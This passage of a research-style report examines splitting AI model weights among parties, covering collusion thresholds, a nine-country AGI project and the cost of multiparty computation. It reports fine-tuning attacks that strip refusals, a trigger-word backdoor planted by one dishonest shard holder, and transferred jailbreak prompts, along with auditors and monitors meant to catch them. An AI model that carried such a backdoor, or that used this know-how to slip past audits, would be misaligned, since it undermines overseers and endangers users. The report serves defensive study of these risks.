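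Freezing layers didn't stop the attack. After training on 100 harmful examples, Llama's refusal rate fell from above 90 percent to 1 percent or less, about the same as with no frozen layers. In five other models with 7 billion to 14 billion weights, it fell to 4 percent or less. When Lee and colleagues repeated the activation test on the retrained Llama, the depth at which refusals returned had moved from layer 15 to layer 27 or 28. The training had suppressed refusals in a different way, by changing the layers that weren't frozen.

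Freezing made the answers less harmful, though by very different amounts. A separate safety-rating model classified 23 to 63 percent of OLMo-2-13B's answers as unsafe, compared with 89 to 95 percent when the attacker could train every layer. For Llama, the figure was still 89 to 92 percent. Many of the harmless answers included a legal or ethical warning rather than an outright refusal.

Training a small part of a model can be enough to remove its safeguards. Training only the first four layers reduced refusals to 32 percent or less in all six models, and at least half of the answers were unsafe. Training only the last four layers removed most refusals in five of the models, but only two of those then gave mostly unsafe answers. The first layers therefore seem the most important to keep from an untrusted party. SOLID also hides the first layers, though for a different reason. But it hides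 only two of Llama2-70B's 80 layers, which may be too few, since Lee and colleagues froze at least half of each model and this did not preserve its refusals.

Their attacker had a complete model to train with, which the holder of a shard lacks. A SOLID customer is in nearly the same position as that attacker, because the TEE on the customer's own machine runs the hidden layers on request. Ben's position is weaker because he would need Ada's and Cleo's servers to process his training examples, which would give Ada and Cleo a chance to notice. How much this would hinder him is unknown.

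Earlier research disagreed about whether freezing helps. *Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) describes it as effective at preserving a model's basic safety, though it makes the model somewhat less adaptable, whereas *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) cites studies in which freezing was not enough. The amount of harmful data may explain much of the difference. With its lower layers frozen, Llama kept refusing harmful requests after training on ten harmful examples but not after 25. When trained on a mixed set of 100 examples, 5 percent of them harmful, it still refused 74 to 92 percent of harmful requests and learned its ordinary task. At 15 percent, it refused only 8 to 14 percent. Freezing can protect a customer whose data accidentally contains a few harmful examples, but an attacker can include enough of them to overcome it.

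### Altering one shard while the group trains

A holder may also want to change the version that everyone else uses. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) divided Llama-3.2-1B into four blocks of four layers and fine-tuned it on conversations about finance. The one dishonest party in the simulation held the second block, so it saw neither the training text nor the model's answers in readable form. It altered only its own layers.

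The finished model behaved normally until a user included a secret trigger word. It then gave safe replies to only 6 percent of harmful requests, compared with 80 percent after training without the attack. Its error on the financial conversations hardly changed, so the other parties would have had little reason to suspect an attack. A further round of safety training stopped a cruder version of the attack from working, but the main version still worked on about 60 percent of harmful requests.

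The dishonest party prepared its changes on a complete copy of the public base model and knew which layers it would hold. Ersoy and colleagues consider a public base model the only realistic choice for this kind of shared training today. If a group instead trained its model in pieces from the beginning and never published it, a dishonest holder would have no complete copy to prepare with. The published attack wouldn't work in that case, though other attacks might. The experiment covered only one small model.

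### Misuse through prompts

Users who find a prompt that gets around a model's refusals don't need to see or change its weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues cite a study in which researchers developed such prompts on open models and used them on closed ones, with success rates of 86.6 percent on GPT-3.5 and 46.9 percent on GPT-4. Both models are old, and developers have since worked on their defences, but dividing GPT-4's weights among several parties would not have changed the result.

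A company that runs its own model can watch for this kind of misuse. OpenAI's *safety checks* says the company may hold back an answer while it checks a suspicious request, and may block individual users. In a model split by layers, the first and last holders could do the same, since they normally see the request and the answer as text. If the model runs on secret shares, perhaps no holder can read the request or the answer. The group would then have to run a filter inside the protocol or require users to show their requests to a reviewer.

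### Checking the computation

Cryptographic tags like those Xue and colleagues use would catch Ben when he changes his share from 81 to 86. But if the agreed computation is a training job that removes the refusals, every tag will be correct. Tags also can't stop a user from misusing the model through prompts.

With readable shards, each holder computes on its own, so the others need some evidence that it used the right weights. Zhou, Luo and colleagues review two methods that companies could use to prove which model they are running:

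- zkLLM produces a mathematical proof that an answer came from a particular model, without revealing anything else. It works for models with up to 13 billion weights, and each proof takes just under 15 minutes.
- TOPLOC records compact fingerprints of the activations. A verifier can use them to detect a different model, prompt or numerical precision, while ignoring the tiny differences that occur between computers.

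Holders could presumably apply similar methods to single shards, though neither was designed for that. A verifier who recalculates activations to compare fingerprints also needs the weights, which partly defeats the purpose of splitting them. This problem is severe in the system that Deng and colleagues propose. Each holder embeds a mark in its layers that is linked to the marks before it, so that a verifier can later establish who trained what. But the verifier can see every layer, and so could remove the safeguards itself. The system also assumes that the holders don't sabotage the training, but the dishonest party in Ersoy and colleagues' experiment did.

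Training makes all these checks harder, because the weights are supposed to change. If the group records the agreed weights only when training ends, the record will include whatever a dishonest holder added along the way. To catch this, the group would have to verify every update to every shard, and even that wouldn't reveal harmful training data.

### Reviewing the job and testing the result

Egler and colleagues tested a more thorough form of approval. They had an AI model, Claude Sonnet 4, use various tools to audit the eight harmful jobs and five harmless ones and rate how dangerous each job was. The table gives the percentage of audits of harmful jobs that raised an alarm when the threshold allowed a false-alarm rate of 1 or 5 percent.

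| What the auditor could use | 1 percent false alarms | 5 percent false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Questions to the models before and after training | 1.4 | 6.9 |
| A standard safety test | 19.4 | 29.4 |
| The training data | 23.1 | 43.1 |
| All three | 35.6 | 58.8 |
| All tools, including a safety test adapted to the suspected attack | 56.2 | 60.1 |

The data was the most useful single source, because it could reveal the code or phrase that made the model misbehave. If MPC hides the data, the holders can only question the model and run a standard test, and the study didn't try that combination. The detection rates at 1 percent false alarms are also unreliable. The study ran only 100 audits of harmless jobs for each set of tools, so 1 percent is a single false alarm, and a set that lacked one tool caught only 4.2 percent of harmful jobs. A newer auditor might do better than Claude Sonnet 4,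 which dates from 2025.

One possible compromise is to show the data to a reviewer trusted by everyone, including the data's owner. The holders would then also need proof that the training uses the reviewed data. Another is to monitor the activations instead of the text. *Towards Safeguarding LLM Fine-tuning APIs against Cipher Attacks* (2025) reports that such monitors were more than 99 percent accurate at detecting models trained to answer in code, including codes new to the monitors. Someone like Ben, who can read the activations in his own layers, might be able to run such a monitor, but if the model is split into secret shares, the monitor would have to run inside the protocol.

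Safety tests of the changed model are the easiest check to combine with splitting, since the holders only have to ask the model questions and read the answers. These tests would easily catch the kind of damage Lee and colleagues caused, where refusals almost disappeared, but would probably miss a model that misbehaves only after a secret trigger.

The result also depends on how the testers define safety. *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (2026) found that fine-tuned models complied with harmful requests more often than they gave harmful answers, so a model can look worse when testers count refusals than when they count unsafe answers. In Lee and colleagues' experiments, the two kinds of score disagreed on 9,653 of 91,090 answers. *Lost in Refusal* (2026) recommends testing in every language the model will serve, even those missing from the training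 data, and having native speakers read a sample of the answers. Disputes are less likely if the holders agree on the tests and the passing score in advance.

### Undoing a harmful change

If the holders discover a harmful change, they might try to repair the model. Lee and colleagues found that removing the two largest components of the change restored most refusals in four models after a short attack. On Llama-3.1-8B, longer training weakened the repair, and an attacker who knew about the repair defeated it completely. A detector meant to warn of such failures flagged only three of 14.

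Restoring an earlier version is simpler and more reliable. This may be the main advantage that splitting offers against someone who can change the model but not copy it. A person who removes the safeguards from a private copy can keep using it forever, but a harmful version of a split model stops working once the holders restore their earlier pieces. This requires that enough holders have kept those pieces and that at least one has noticed a problem.

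## How many parties must collude

Splitting protects a model only as long as the holders don't pool their pieces. If each holder has some of the layers in readable form, the risk grows gradually, because each extra colluder leaves fewer layers to rebuild. If the weights are secret-shared, a group one short of the threshold can recover nothing, but one more colluder gives it the whole model. A higher threshold makes theft harder, but it also means that fewer holders are needed to block the model's use by refusing to cooperate, or to make the model unrecoverable by losing their shares.

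### What a threshold buys and costs

If every share is needed to recover the weights, one honest holder is enough to protect them. But any holder can then veto any use of the model, and losing a single share makes the weights unrecoverable.

The International Association for Cryptologic Research required keys from all three trustees to decrypt the results of its 2025 election. One trustee lost his key, so the association had to nullify the vote, according to Schneier on Security's *IACR Nullifies Election Because of Lost Decryption Key*. The cryptographers had apparently considered collusion a much greater risk than being unable to decrypt the results, as heise online's *WTF* points out. For the rerun, they lowered the threshold to two of the three trustees, the journalist Graham Turner reports.

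With n holders and a threshold of k, any k holders can recover the weights, and any n − k + 1 can prevent this by refusing. The weights remain recoverable after the loss of up to n − k shares.

Suppose there are nine holders. In a given year, a thief has a 10 percent chance of stealing any particular share, and each holder has a 10 percent chance of losing its own. If all these events are independent, the threshold has these effects:

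| Shares needed | Holders who can block | Chance that the thief gets the model | Chance that the holders lose it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 9 | 8 | 22.5 percent | 1 in 12 million |
| 5 of 9 | 5 | 1 in 1,100 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 6 of 9 | 4 | 1 in 16,000 | 1 in 120 |
| 9 of 9 | 1 | 1 in a billion | 61 percent |

With a threshold of two, the model is more likely to be stolen than a complete copy on one server with the same 10 percent risk. Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev (2019) warn in *Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* that a low threshold can make an attack easier than it would be without sharing, because every share is another target.

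The same scheme can have different limits for different kinds of failure. If signing requires all three shares of a key, two dishonest holders learn nothing about the key, but one can stop the group from signing or spoil the signature. In its January 2026 call for threshold schemes, NIST therefore requires designers to state which limit applies to each security property and what happens when attackers exceed it. The holders of a split model would need the same information, since the number of holders needed to steal the weights may differ from the number needed to tamper with them.

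### Honest and dishonest majorities

When the holders run a model on shares, the guarantees depend on how many of them are dishonest. The standard results for malicious parties are:

- If fewer than a third are dishonest, the parties can compute anything securely, and the honest ones always get the correct result.
- If fewer than half are dishonest, the same is true as long as the parties have a broadcast channel, which ensures that everyone receives the same message.
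- If half or more are dishonest, the parties can still keep their shares secret and avoid accepting a false result. But the dishonest ones can stop the computation, and they may see the result while the others get nothing.

An honest majority also makes the computation more efficient. Keller explains in *The Many Flavors of Multiparty Computation* that the parties can then use secret sharing alone, whereas protection against a dishonest majority requires additional cryptography based on hard mathematical problems.

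The toy example with a threshold of two shows why the number of parties matters. Ada, Ben and Cleo hold shares 10, 13 and 16 of the weight 7, which are the values of the line 7 + 3x at x = 1, 2 and 3. Their shares of the activation 5 are 6, 7 and 8, from the line 5 + x. Each holder multiplies their own two shares, which gives 60, 91 and 128. Multiplying the two lines gives a parabola, which equals 35, the correct product, at x = 0. The holders then exchange messages to turn their results into shares on a new straight line for the next step.

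Determining a parabola takes three points, so this method needs all three holders. Ada and Ben could steal the weights together, since two points determine a line, but they would need Cleo to run the model on shares with this method. In general, if recovering the weights takes k holders, this method needs 2k − 1 to run the model.

### Two servers or three

If one of two parties is dishonest, there is no honest majority. Keller gives the example of a protocol in which one party has to send the last message before the other can learn the result. If the sender is dishonest, it can withhold that message and keep the result to itself.

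Ma and colleagues assume that at most one of their two servers is dishonest and that even that server follows the protocol. *Silent Guardians* (2026), which presents a two-server system for using decision trees privately, notes that every design of this kind must assume the servers don't collude, because their two shares together always reveal the secret.

A third server allows more efficient methods, and with a threshold of two, the weights can still be recovered if one share is lost. But two colluders are still enough to steal the model, and there are now three possible pairs instead of one. To require three colluders and still use the method above, a group needs at least five holders.

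*P<sup>2</sup>RAG* (2026), a system for searching private documents, cites a list from Microsoft of reasons to assume that servers won't collude: collusion may be physically infeasible, too expensive, illegal or contrary to the parties' business interests, and attackers who break into different systems may be unable to coordinate. *Silent Guardians* suggests incentives that make collusion unprofitable. Its servers also don't communicate during the computation, whereas servers running a language model on shares must.

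These reasons are weaker when the secret is a model worth hundreds of millions of dollars. Two holders might both profit from an unrestricted copy, and the others might never find out because copying a share doesn't interrupt the service.

### An international project with nine holders

In Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), the philosopher William MacAskill proposes splitting an AI model's weights among the project's founding countries. Forethought is a research organisation, and AGI here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people can. The project would have nine founders: the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. If technically feasible, it would encrypt the weights and give each founder a part, and two thirds of the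 founders would have to agree to decrypt them. Six countries could therefore decrypt the weights, and four could prevent this by refusing.

Dividing the weights is meant to guard against defection by the United States, which might otherwise take full control of the project's data centres after creating AGI. MacAskill models the project on Intelsat, an international organisation that began building a satellite network in the 1960s. According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), the United States started with 60.1 percent of Intelsat's votes, but important decisions needed some allied votes too. The project needs a guard beyond voting rules like these because they restrain only members who obey them.

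The first five countries on the list belong to the Five Eyes intelligence alliance. Even if all five colluded, they would still need one of the other four, which MacAskill includes because they are essential to making advanced chips.

The threshold doesn't quite match the project's voting rules. Releasing the weights would take two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders. The United States would have 52 percent of the votes, so no release could pass without it. But six of the other eight countries could together decrypt the weights, whatever the vote.

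The project could split the decryption key into two additive shares, give one to the United States, and divide the other among the remaining eight countries with a threshold of five. Decryption would then require the United States and at least five of the others. But the United States could block every decryption, and if it lost its share, nobody could ever decrypt the model.

### After decryption

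MacAskill suggests Shamir's scheme "or a similar method" in a footnote to Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI*, a republished version of his proposal. Like any scheme that only splits stored weights, this would stop protecting them once the project decrypted them and loaded them into its data centres. Half of those data centres would be in the United States, and an American government that seized them would then have the whole model. It could also take the weights during training, when they would be readable, without waiting for the founders to decrypt them.

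The draft treaty requires that nobody can realistically alter the models to make them unsafe. Once the weights are decrypted, the threshold no longer helps meet that requirement, so the project would have to rely on its other protections. It would have very strong information security, and the leaders of all the founding countries would have access to kill switches for the data centres. A kill switch could interrupt a takeover, but it couldn't erase a copy already moved elsewhere.

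MacAskill doubts that the United States would accept the kill switches. In his milder alternative, each founder owns a share of the chips and can destroy its share if it thinks other countries are breaking the agreement. A defector would then have less computing power but would keep any weights on its own machines.

The founders could avoid decrypting the weights by running the model on shares. But with a threshold of six, the weights have to stay secret even if five of the nine countries, a majority, collude. The simple method needs 2k − 1 holders for a threshold of k, so it would need 11. The founders would have to either use protocols for a dishonest majority, which take more computing resources, or lower the threshold to five. With a threshold of five, the simple method would need the computers of all nine countries for every answer.

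MacAskill calls the proposal a work in progress and doesn't plan to develop it further. He has also become more hesitant about whether such a project is desirable.

### Whether the holders are independent

The probabilities for nine holders assumed that thefts were independent. Suppose instead that all nine store their shares with the same cloud company, and that a thief has a 1 percent chance of breaking into its central systems. With a threshold of six, the chance of losing the model to a thief rises from 1 in 16,000 to at least 1 in 100. If three cloud companies store three shares each, any two of them together have the six shares the agreement requires, so the real threshold is two companies.

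Shared technology has a similar effect, because one flaw can expose every holder who uses the same product. Brandão and colleagues recommend considering differences in operating systems, suppliers, processor designs, locations and access controls. *P<sup>2</sup>RAG* notes that the messaging service Signal protects some user data with secure hardware from different platforms, so that it doesn't have to trust a single manufacturer. Using different hardware would be harder for holders who run a large model on shares, since few companies make suitable chips.

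Legal and commercial ties can also reduce the number of parties that must collude. If three American companies each hold one of three necessary shares, a dishonest employee at one of them can't recover the model, but a government with the legal power to demand all three shares could. Competing companies may later merge, take on the same major investor or become dependent on each other's business. In an open network, one person may hold several shares under different names.

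MacAskill chose the Five Eyes countries partly because they already have arrangements for sharing sensitive information. Those arrangements would help the project keep its secrets from outsiders, but they would also make it easier for five of the nine holders to collude.

### Replacing stolen shares

Holders can refresh their shares to defend against a thief who collects them one at a time. In Shamir's scheme, this means drawing a new line through the same secret, which the holders can do without a dealer and without reassembling the weight. Ada, Ben and Cleo each draw a random line that starts at 0 and send each of the others the line's height at that person's position. If the slopes are 4, 2 and 5, the three lines add up to one with a slope of 11, so Ada adds 11 to her share, Ben adds 22 and Cleo adds 33. Their new shares are 21, 35 and 49, which lie on the line 7 + 14x, so the weight is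 still 7. A thief who combines Ada's old share, 10, with Ben's new one, 35, gets −15 instead of 7.

The holders can refresh their shares at regular intervals, even if they haven't detected a theft. Shorter intervals give a thief less time to collect enough shares from the same period. NIST asks designers to discuss how their schemes could recover from attackers who compromise more and more parties over time.

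For weights in storage, the group can encrypt the file and split only the short decryption key into shares, which are quick to refresh. Holders who want to run the model on shares have to refresh a share of every weight.

Refreshing protects against thieves but not against holders who collude, because they have current shares. Brandão and colleagues note that a group can change its threshold or membership when it refreshes. But if the nine countries raised their threshold from six to seven, any six that had secretly kept their old shares could still recover the model.

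### A developer who keeps a full copy

A developer who trained the whole model and kept a copy can remove the safety fine-tuning without colluding with anyone, however high the threshold is. In MacAskill's plan, the project would contract development out to one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. He doesn't describe a way to check that they delete their copies.

Developers save versions of the weights throughout training, and a version from the end of pre-training has never had any safety fine-tuning. A company that kept such a version could hand over the final weights, delete its own copy of them and still have a capable model without safeguards.

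Brandão and colleagues mention that a dealer, the party who divides a secret, can use cryptography to prove that part of a key has the right mathematical form without revealing the key. No such proof can establish that the dealer has deleted every copy. Inspectors could supervise the deletion and search the company's systems, but they couldn't rule out a copy stored somewhere else.

Martic et al. and Long et al. propose that the parties train the model jointly, with its weights divided from the start. Every saved version would also have to stay divided.

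An international project could split the weights by placing different layers in different countries. If each country's share of the layers matched its share of the computing power, the United States would have about half of them in readable form. MacAskill expects the largest training run to cost $1 trillion by the end of the decade. Rebuilding the missing half of such a model would cost $400 billion if it took 40 percent of the original training, as full recovery did in many of the 2018 experiments on much smaller models. That would deter almost anyone, but a government that had seized half of the project's data centres would already have much of the computing power it needed.

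## What it costs to run a split model

Running a model on secret shares with a high threshold gives the best protection against collusion but is the slowest option. On ordinary hardware, a model with 70 billion weights produces a token in tens of milliseconds. *A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) estimates that cryptographic methods would take 1,000 to 100,000 times as long. Dividing the model by layers adds little more than the time needed to send activations from one holder to the next. Disguising weights on an untrusted processor adds overhead that varies widely but is usually far below that of MPC.

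### Where the time goes in MPC

When a transformer runs on an ordinary computer, matrix multiplications take most of the time. Under secure multi-party computation (MPC), the bottleneck is softmax, GELU and layer normalisation, because each takes many rounds of communication, and in every round the parties have to wait for data to arrive before they can continue.

Ma and colleagues timed their two-server system, FuseFSS, on BERT-base, which has 110 million weights, with a text of 128 tokens. They then projected the time for two slower networks by adding the computing time, the data transfer time and the delay in every round. Their figures imply about 1,100 rounds for one pass through the model. The last column of the table applies the same formula to the connection between Seoul and Stockholm that Seo, Catak and colleagues used in the experiments for *Federated Inference* (2026).

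| | Local network | Wider network | Seoul to Stockholm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data per second | 1 GB | 400 MB | 15 MB |
| Round-trip delay | 0.5 ms | 4 ms | 250 ms |
| Computing | 1.0 s | 1.0 s | 1.0 s |
| Transferring data | 1.8 s | 4.5 s | 119 s |
| Waiting for messages | 0.6 s | 4.5 s | 279 s |
| Total | 3.4 s | 9.9 s | about 400 s |

Faster processors would therefore make almost no difference to holders on different continents.

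These times don't include preparing the random numbers and keys that the servers need in advance. For this one pass, FuseFSS used 13.7 GB of this material, while the model's weights would fit in 0.2 GB. The material took about a second to generate, and the servers can't reuse any of it. When Ma and colleagues lengthened the text from 32 tokens to 512, the time rose about tenfold and the data exchanged rose 35-fold.

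### From minutes to seconds per token

*PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports a headline speed of about five minutes per token for LLaMA-7B running across three servers. The detailed results were faster. After an eight-token prompt, the first new token took 200 seconds and the second took another 164. Each server had 128 processor threads and 1 TB of memory, and the network carried 20 gigabits per second with a delay of 0.1 milliseconds. Das and colleagues class these as end-to-end times, which means they include preparation.

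PUMA also needs more memory, because it stores every number in 64 bits and gives each server two of the three shares. A model with 7 billion weights takes up 112 GB per server, compared with 14 GB for an ordinary 16-bit copy.

Two-server systems that use function secret sharing on graphics processors are much faster. Ma and colleagues compared FuseFSS with SIGMA, a 2024 system of this kind, giving each party one workstation graphics processor, an RTX PRO 6000 Blackwell. The times in the third and fourth columns exclude preparation, and the last two columns give FuseFSS's preparation.

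| Model | Tokens in the text | SIGMA | FuseFSS | Prepared material | Time to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 16 | 6.1 s | 5.6 s | 69 GB | 3.9 s |
| LLaMA-7B | 64 | 10.9 s | 8.9 s | 134 GB | 5.1 s |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 16 | 6.5 s | 6.2 s | 83 GB | 4.3 s |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 64 | 12.5 s | 10.6 s | 160 GB | 6.6 s |

FuseFSS is faster than SIGMA because it speeds up the non-linear functions and the rounding that fixed-point arithmetic requires. On BERT-base, these operations took 56 percent of SIGMA's time and 42 percent of FuseFSS's.

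FuseFSS's six seconds per token is about 30 times faster than PUMA's time, though much of the difference comes from the test conditions. PUMA used no graphics processors, and FuseFSS's two parties had a connection so fast that communication took only 0.13 of the 1.15 seconds in the BERT-base test. FuseFSS also treats the weights as public by default, so running a split model should take longer than the times in the table.

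Das and colleagues compared 62 systems and concluded that only one of the 1,891 possible pairs had published results under matching conditions. BumbleBee, a two-party system published in 2025, took 832 seconds per token in total on ordinary processors. NEXUS, which uses homomorphic encryption, took 52 seconds per token on four A100 graphics processors, averaged over a batch of 32 requests. A single request would take about 28 minutes per token.

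### Adding holders and moving them apart

Seo and colleagues measured how processing time grows with the number of parties. They used additive sharing, so each extra party also raises the number that must collude to steal the model. The table shows the time to process one image with each of two very small networks, which both take less than a millisecond without MPC.

| Parties | Network with 0.8 million weights | Network with 1.1 million weights |
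|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 s | 0.47 s |
| 3 | 0.11 s | 1.23 s |
| 4 | 0.16 s | 1.81 s |
| 5 | 0.27 s | 3.27 s |

Going from two parties to five made the smaller network almost four times slower and the larger one seven times slower. All the parties ran on one laptop, so network delay didn't contribute. Seo and colleagues attribute the slowdown to the extra arithmetic that more shares require. They say the parties didn't compete for computing power, but five parties on an eight-core laptop may well have slowed one another down. Nobody appears to have published a similar test on a large language model.

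In another test, three parties ran ResNet-18, an image classifier, at increasing distances from each other. Running it took 6 seconds when all three were in the same data centre in Stockholm, 44 seconds when they were in London, Paris and Stockholm, and just over six minutes when they were in South Africa, Sweden and South Korea.

A project with nine member countries would be safer with a server in each country, but those servers would spend most of their time waiting for data from one another. Putting all nine in one building would make the model run much faster, but the holders would no longer be independent.

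### Models larger than 13 billion weights

No one has measured the cost of running a frontier-size model under MPC. According to Das and colleagues, the largest model anyone has run with conventional cryptographic protection has 13 billion weights. SIGMA ran it in 2024, while leading public models have passed a trillion weights. CryptoMoE ran a larger model, with 16.4 billion weights, but that model uses only about 2.8 billion of them for each token. FLUTE ran one with 70 billion but encrypted only part of the computation.

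Das and colleagues therefore extrapolated from the published results. The table gives the estimated time for one token.

| System | Published, 7–13 billion weights | Projected, 70 billion | Projected, 405 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIGMA, two parties and a dealer | 23–38 s | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| PUMA, three parties | 164 s | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| BumbleBee, two parties | 832 s | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |

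SIGMA's times again exclude preparation. At 70 billion weights, each pass would use about 1.4 TB of prepared keys, and sending them over a fast local network would take 20 minutes, ten times as long as the computation. The projections for the other two systems start from a single model size, so they are reliable only to an order of magnitude.

Almost all of the evidence also concerns parties that follow the rules. Of the 62 systems, 55 assume semi-honest parties and only four protect against malicious ones. Checks against tampering, like those in Xue and colleagues' design, would lengthen all the times above.

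### Fine-tuning on shares

The review by Das and colleagues covers only systems for running models. Researchers have also built systems for training models under MPC, including Orca, which uses function secret sharing on graphics processors. But nobody appears to have published the cost of fine-tuning a language model with billions of weights under MPC.

FuseFSS's results allow a rough estimate of training time. In ordinary training, running the model forwards takes about a third of the computing, and working out the corrections to its weights takes the rest. If those proportions also held when computing on shares, two graphics processors could train LLaMA-7B on 64 tokens every 27 seconds. A million tokens would take about five days and use at least 2,000 TB of prepared material. Larger batches would probably be more efficient, but keeping the weights secret and using a real network would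 slow training down.

A group that updates its model a few times a year could perhaps accept this, but it couldn't train the model from scratch the same way. O'Brien and colleagues used 550 billion tokens to pre-train models of about this size, which would take one pair of processors more than 7,000 years at the estimated speed. Ten thousand pairs would need almost nine months, even if they divided the work perfectly. Groups that want MPC will therefore have to start with a model trained in the ordinary way, despite the risk that someone kept a copy.

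The slowness of training on shares doesn't protect the safeguards either. If the 100 harmful examples in Lee and colleagues' attack were each 200 tokens long, one pass through them would take a little over two hours.

### Passing activations between holders

When each party can read the layers it holds, the parties exchange very little data. LLaMA-7B passes 4,096 numbers per token from one layer to the next, or 8 kilobytes at 16-bit precision. PUMA's servers exchanged about 2.1 GB per token for the same model, roughly 250,000 times as much.

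Ada, Ben and Cleo also need to send only three messages per token, including the one that returns the new token to Ada. If every message took an eighth of a second, as between Seoul and Stockholm, the delay would be less than 0.4 seconds per token. An extra holder adds one message per token but no extra computing. While one answer is in transit, the holders can work on others, so distance slows each user down without leaving much of the hardware idle.

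Petals, a 2023 system that runs models on volunteers' computers, reached about 6 tokens per second with a 70-billion-weight model, according to Long and colleagues. Companies already divide large models among many processors in a data centre because the models don't fit on one. Parties that each hold part of a model could probably run it much faster than Petals did if their data centres had good connections to each other.

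Changing the shards regularly, as UPMs do, adds little to the overhead of running a split model. Long and colleagues tested Llama-3.2-1B on an A100, changing the shards every 30 seconds. During inference, latency rose by about 3 percent, data sent by 0.1 percent, and GPU memory use by 10 percent, or around 1 GB. In training, the changes added 1.6 percent to the time and less than 1 percent to the memory, because training already takes much more of both than inference.

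A real network would add further delay, and the overhead may be higher for larger models. Each change of the shards took about 0.05 seconds, almost all of it spent generating the random matrix. A model four times as wide needs a matrix with 16 times as many numbers, which standard methods take about 64 times as long to generate. The participants could compensate by changing the shards less often or preparing matrices in advance.

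### Disguised weights and trusted hardware

Disguising the data a TEE sends to an untrusted processor can add fairly little computation. Belikov and Fedotov (2026), in *Good-Enough LLM Obfuscation (GELO)*, measured a computing overhead of 20 to 30 percent for Llama-2 7B when a trusted graphics processor sent some of its multiplications to an untrusted one. In their remote prototype, however, moving the data took longer than the computation. GELO also hides only the user's data and leaves the weights readable.

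Hiding the weights can add much more overhead, as the 13-fold slowdown in Saini and colleagues' tests indicates. In MOSAIC, the trusted part takes 43 milliseconds per token, which alone would limit a single user to 23 tokens per second, and its three untrusted processors add more time. Merbaum and colleagues report that their system, Maverick, generated tokens 10 to 12 times faster than MOSAIC with one untrusted processor. But Maverick doesn't hide the weights, and the comparison leaves out the time needed to prepare its random masks.

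Companies with recent server hardware can avoid these costs by running the whole model inside a graphics processor's TEE instead of splitting it. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, with the right software and settings, NVIDIA's Blackwell processors run almost as fast with a TEE as without one. Zhou and colleagues also report a small slowdown for the older Hopper processors.

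### The time for a 500-token answer

A 500-token answer is a little less than a page of text. The table multiplies the published or projected speeds by 500.

| Method | Weights | Time per token | Time for the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| PUMA, advertised speed (2023) | 7 billion | 5 minutes | 42 hours |
| PUMA, measured speed (2023) | 7 billion | 164 s | 23 hours |
| FuseFSS, without preparation (2026) | 7 billion | 5.6 s | 46 minutes |
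| SIGMA, projected, without preparation | 70 billion | 115 s | 16 hours |
| Petals (2023) | 70 billion | 0.17 s | 83 s |

In 2023, dividing a model by layers was about 1,800 times faster than PUMA's advertised speed, even though the divided model was ten times larger. The figure for FuseFSS is optimistic because it assumes the speed for a 16-token text even as the text grows with every new token.

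Chatbots need at least a few tokens per second, and layer splitting is the only way of dividing a model between parties that is fast enough for them. Software agents may write tens of thousands of tokens for one task. At Petals' speed, 50,000 tokens would take more than two hours, which is tolerable for work that runs overnight but not for someone waiting for the result.

MPC is better suited to tasks with very short answers. A model that reads a short message and gives a one-word verdict produces only one or two tokens, so the delay could be tolerable for holders on a fast network. Small classifiers like BERT-base are practical even when the holders are in different cities. MPC might also suit a very dangerous model that its holders use only a few times a month, if they can wait days for a page of text.

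For rare uses, the delay is a bigger obstacle than the price. If a graphics processor rents for $2 an hour, an answer that takes FuseFSS 46 minutes on two of them costs about $3, whereas an ordinary server can produce the same answer for a fraction of a cent. A government could easily pay $3 per answer for a few important questions, but a company with millions of users could not.

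## Splitting compared with open-weight release and single-company hosting

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it at full speed on their own hardware, without partners or a protocol. Most leading closed models are also kept whole, but one company holds each model's weights and sells access to the model. A split model costs more to run than either, so it is only worth using if it provides protection that they don't.

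### The case for open release

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives examples of what people do with models they control, without having to ask a company for permission. A broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand builds speech models for te reo Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. Farmers in East Africa diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model that runs offline on a phone. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and training code.

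A customer of a hosted model has much less control than the user of a downloaded one. *OML* (Cheng, Contente and colleagues, 2024) points out that the company can filter what customers send, alter the answers or replace the model without asking. Customers also can't check how the company handles their data. A downloaded model stays the same until its user changes it, and a hospital that runs one on its own computers keeps its patients' records private.

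Open weights also help safety researchers. Casper and colleagues note that the release of DeepSeek R1 let outsiders study the safety of a model close to the leading ones. Huang, Lee, Ersoy and their colleagues all ran their experiments on models anyone can download. If every capable model were split, outsiders would need the holders' consent for this kind of work.

Open release also spreads power more widely than splitting does, because nine countries that hold a model jointly, for example, can still refuse to let anyone else use it.

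Outsiders can study what an open-weight model does, but they can't fully trace where it learned to do it without information about its training data. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none included the training data information that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

The main disadvantage of open-weight release is that developers lose control of the model. Casper and colleagues report that users have fine-tuned thousands of open text models to disable their safeguards, and that modified open image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material. Users can delete any filter that comes with the weights. Developers also can't recall a model after releasing its weights. When testers found in April 2025 that an update to GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, OpenAI restored the previous version.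 It couldn't do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month.

### Safeguards built into released weights

Open release would be much safer if developers could build safeguards that survive fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues think that enough fine-tuning can undo any safeguard, so the realistic aim is to make removal difficult.

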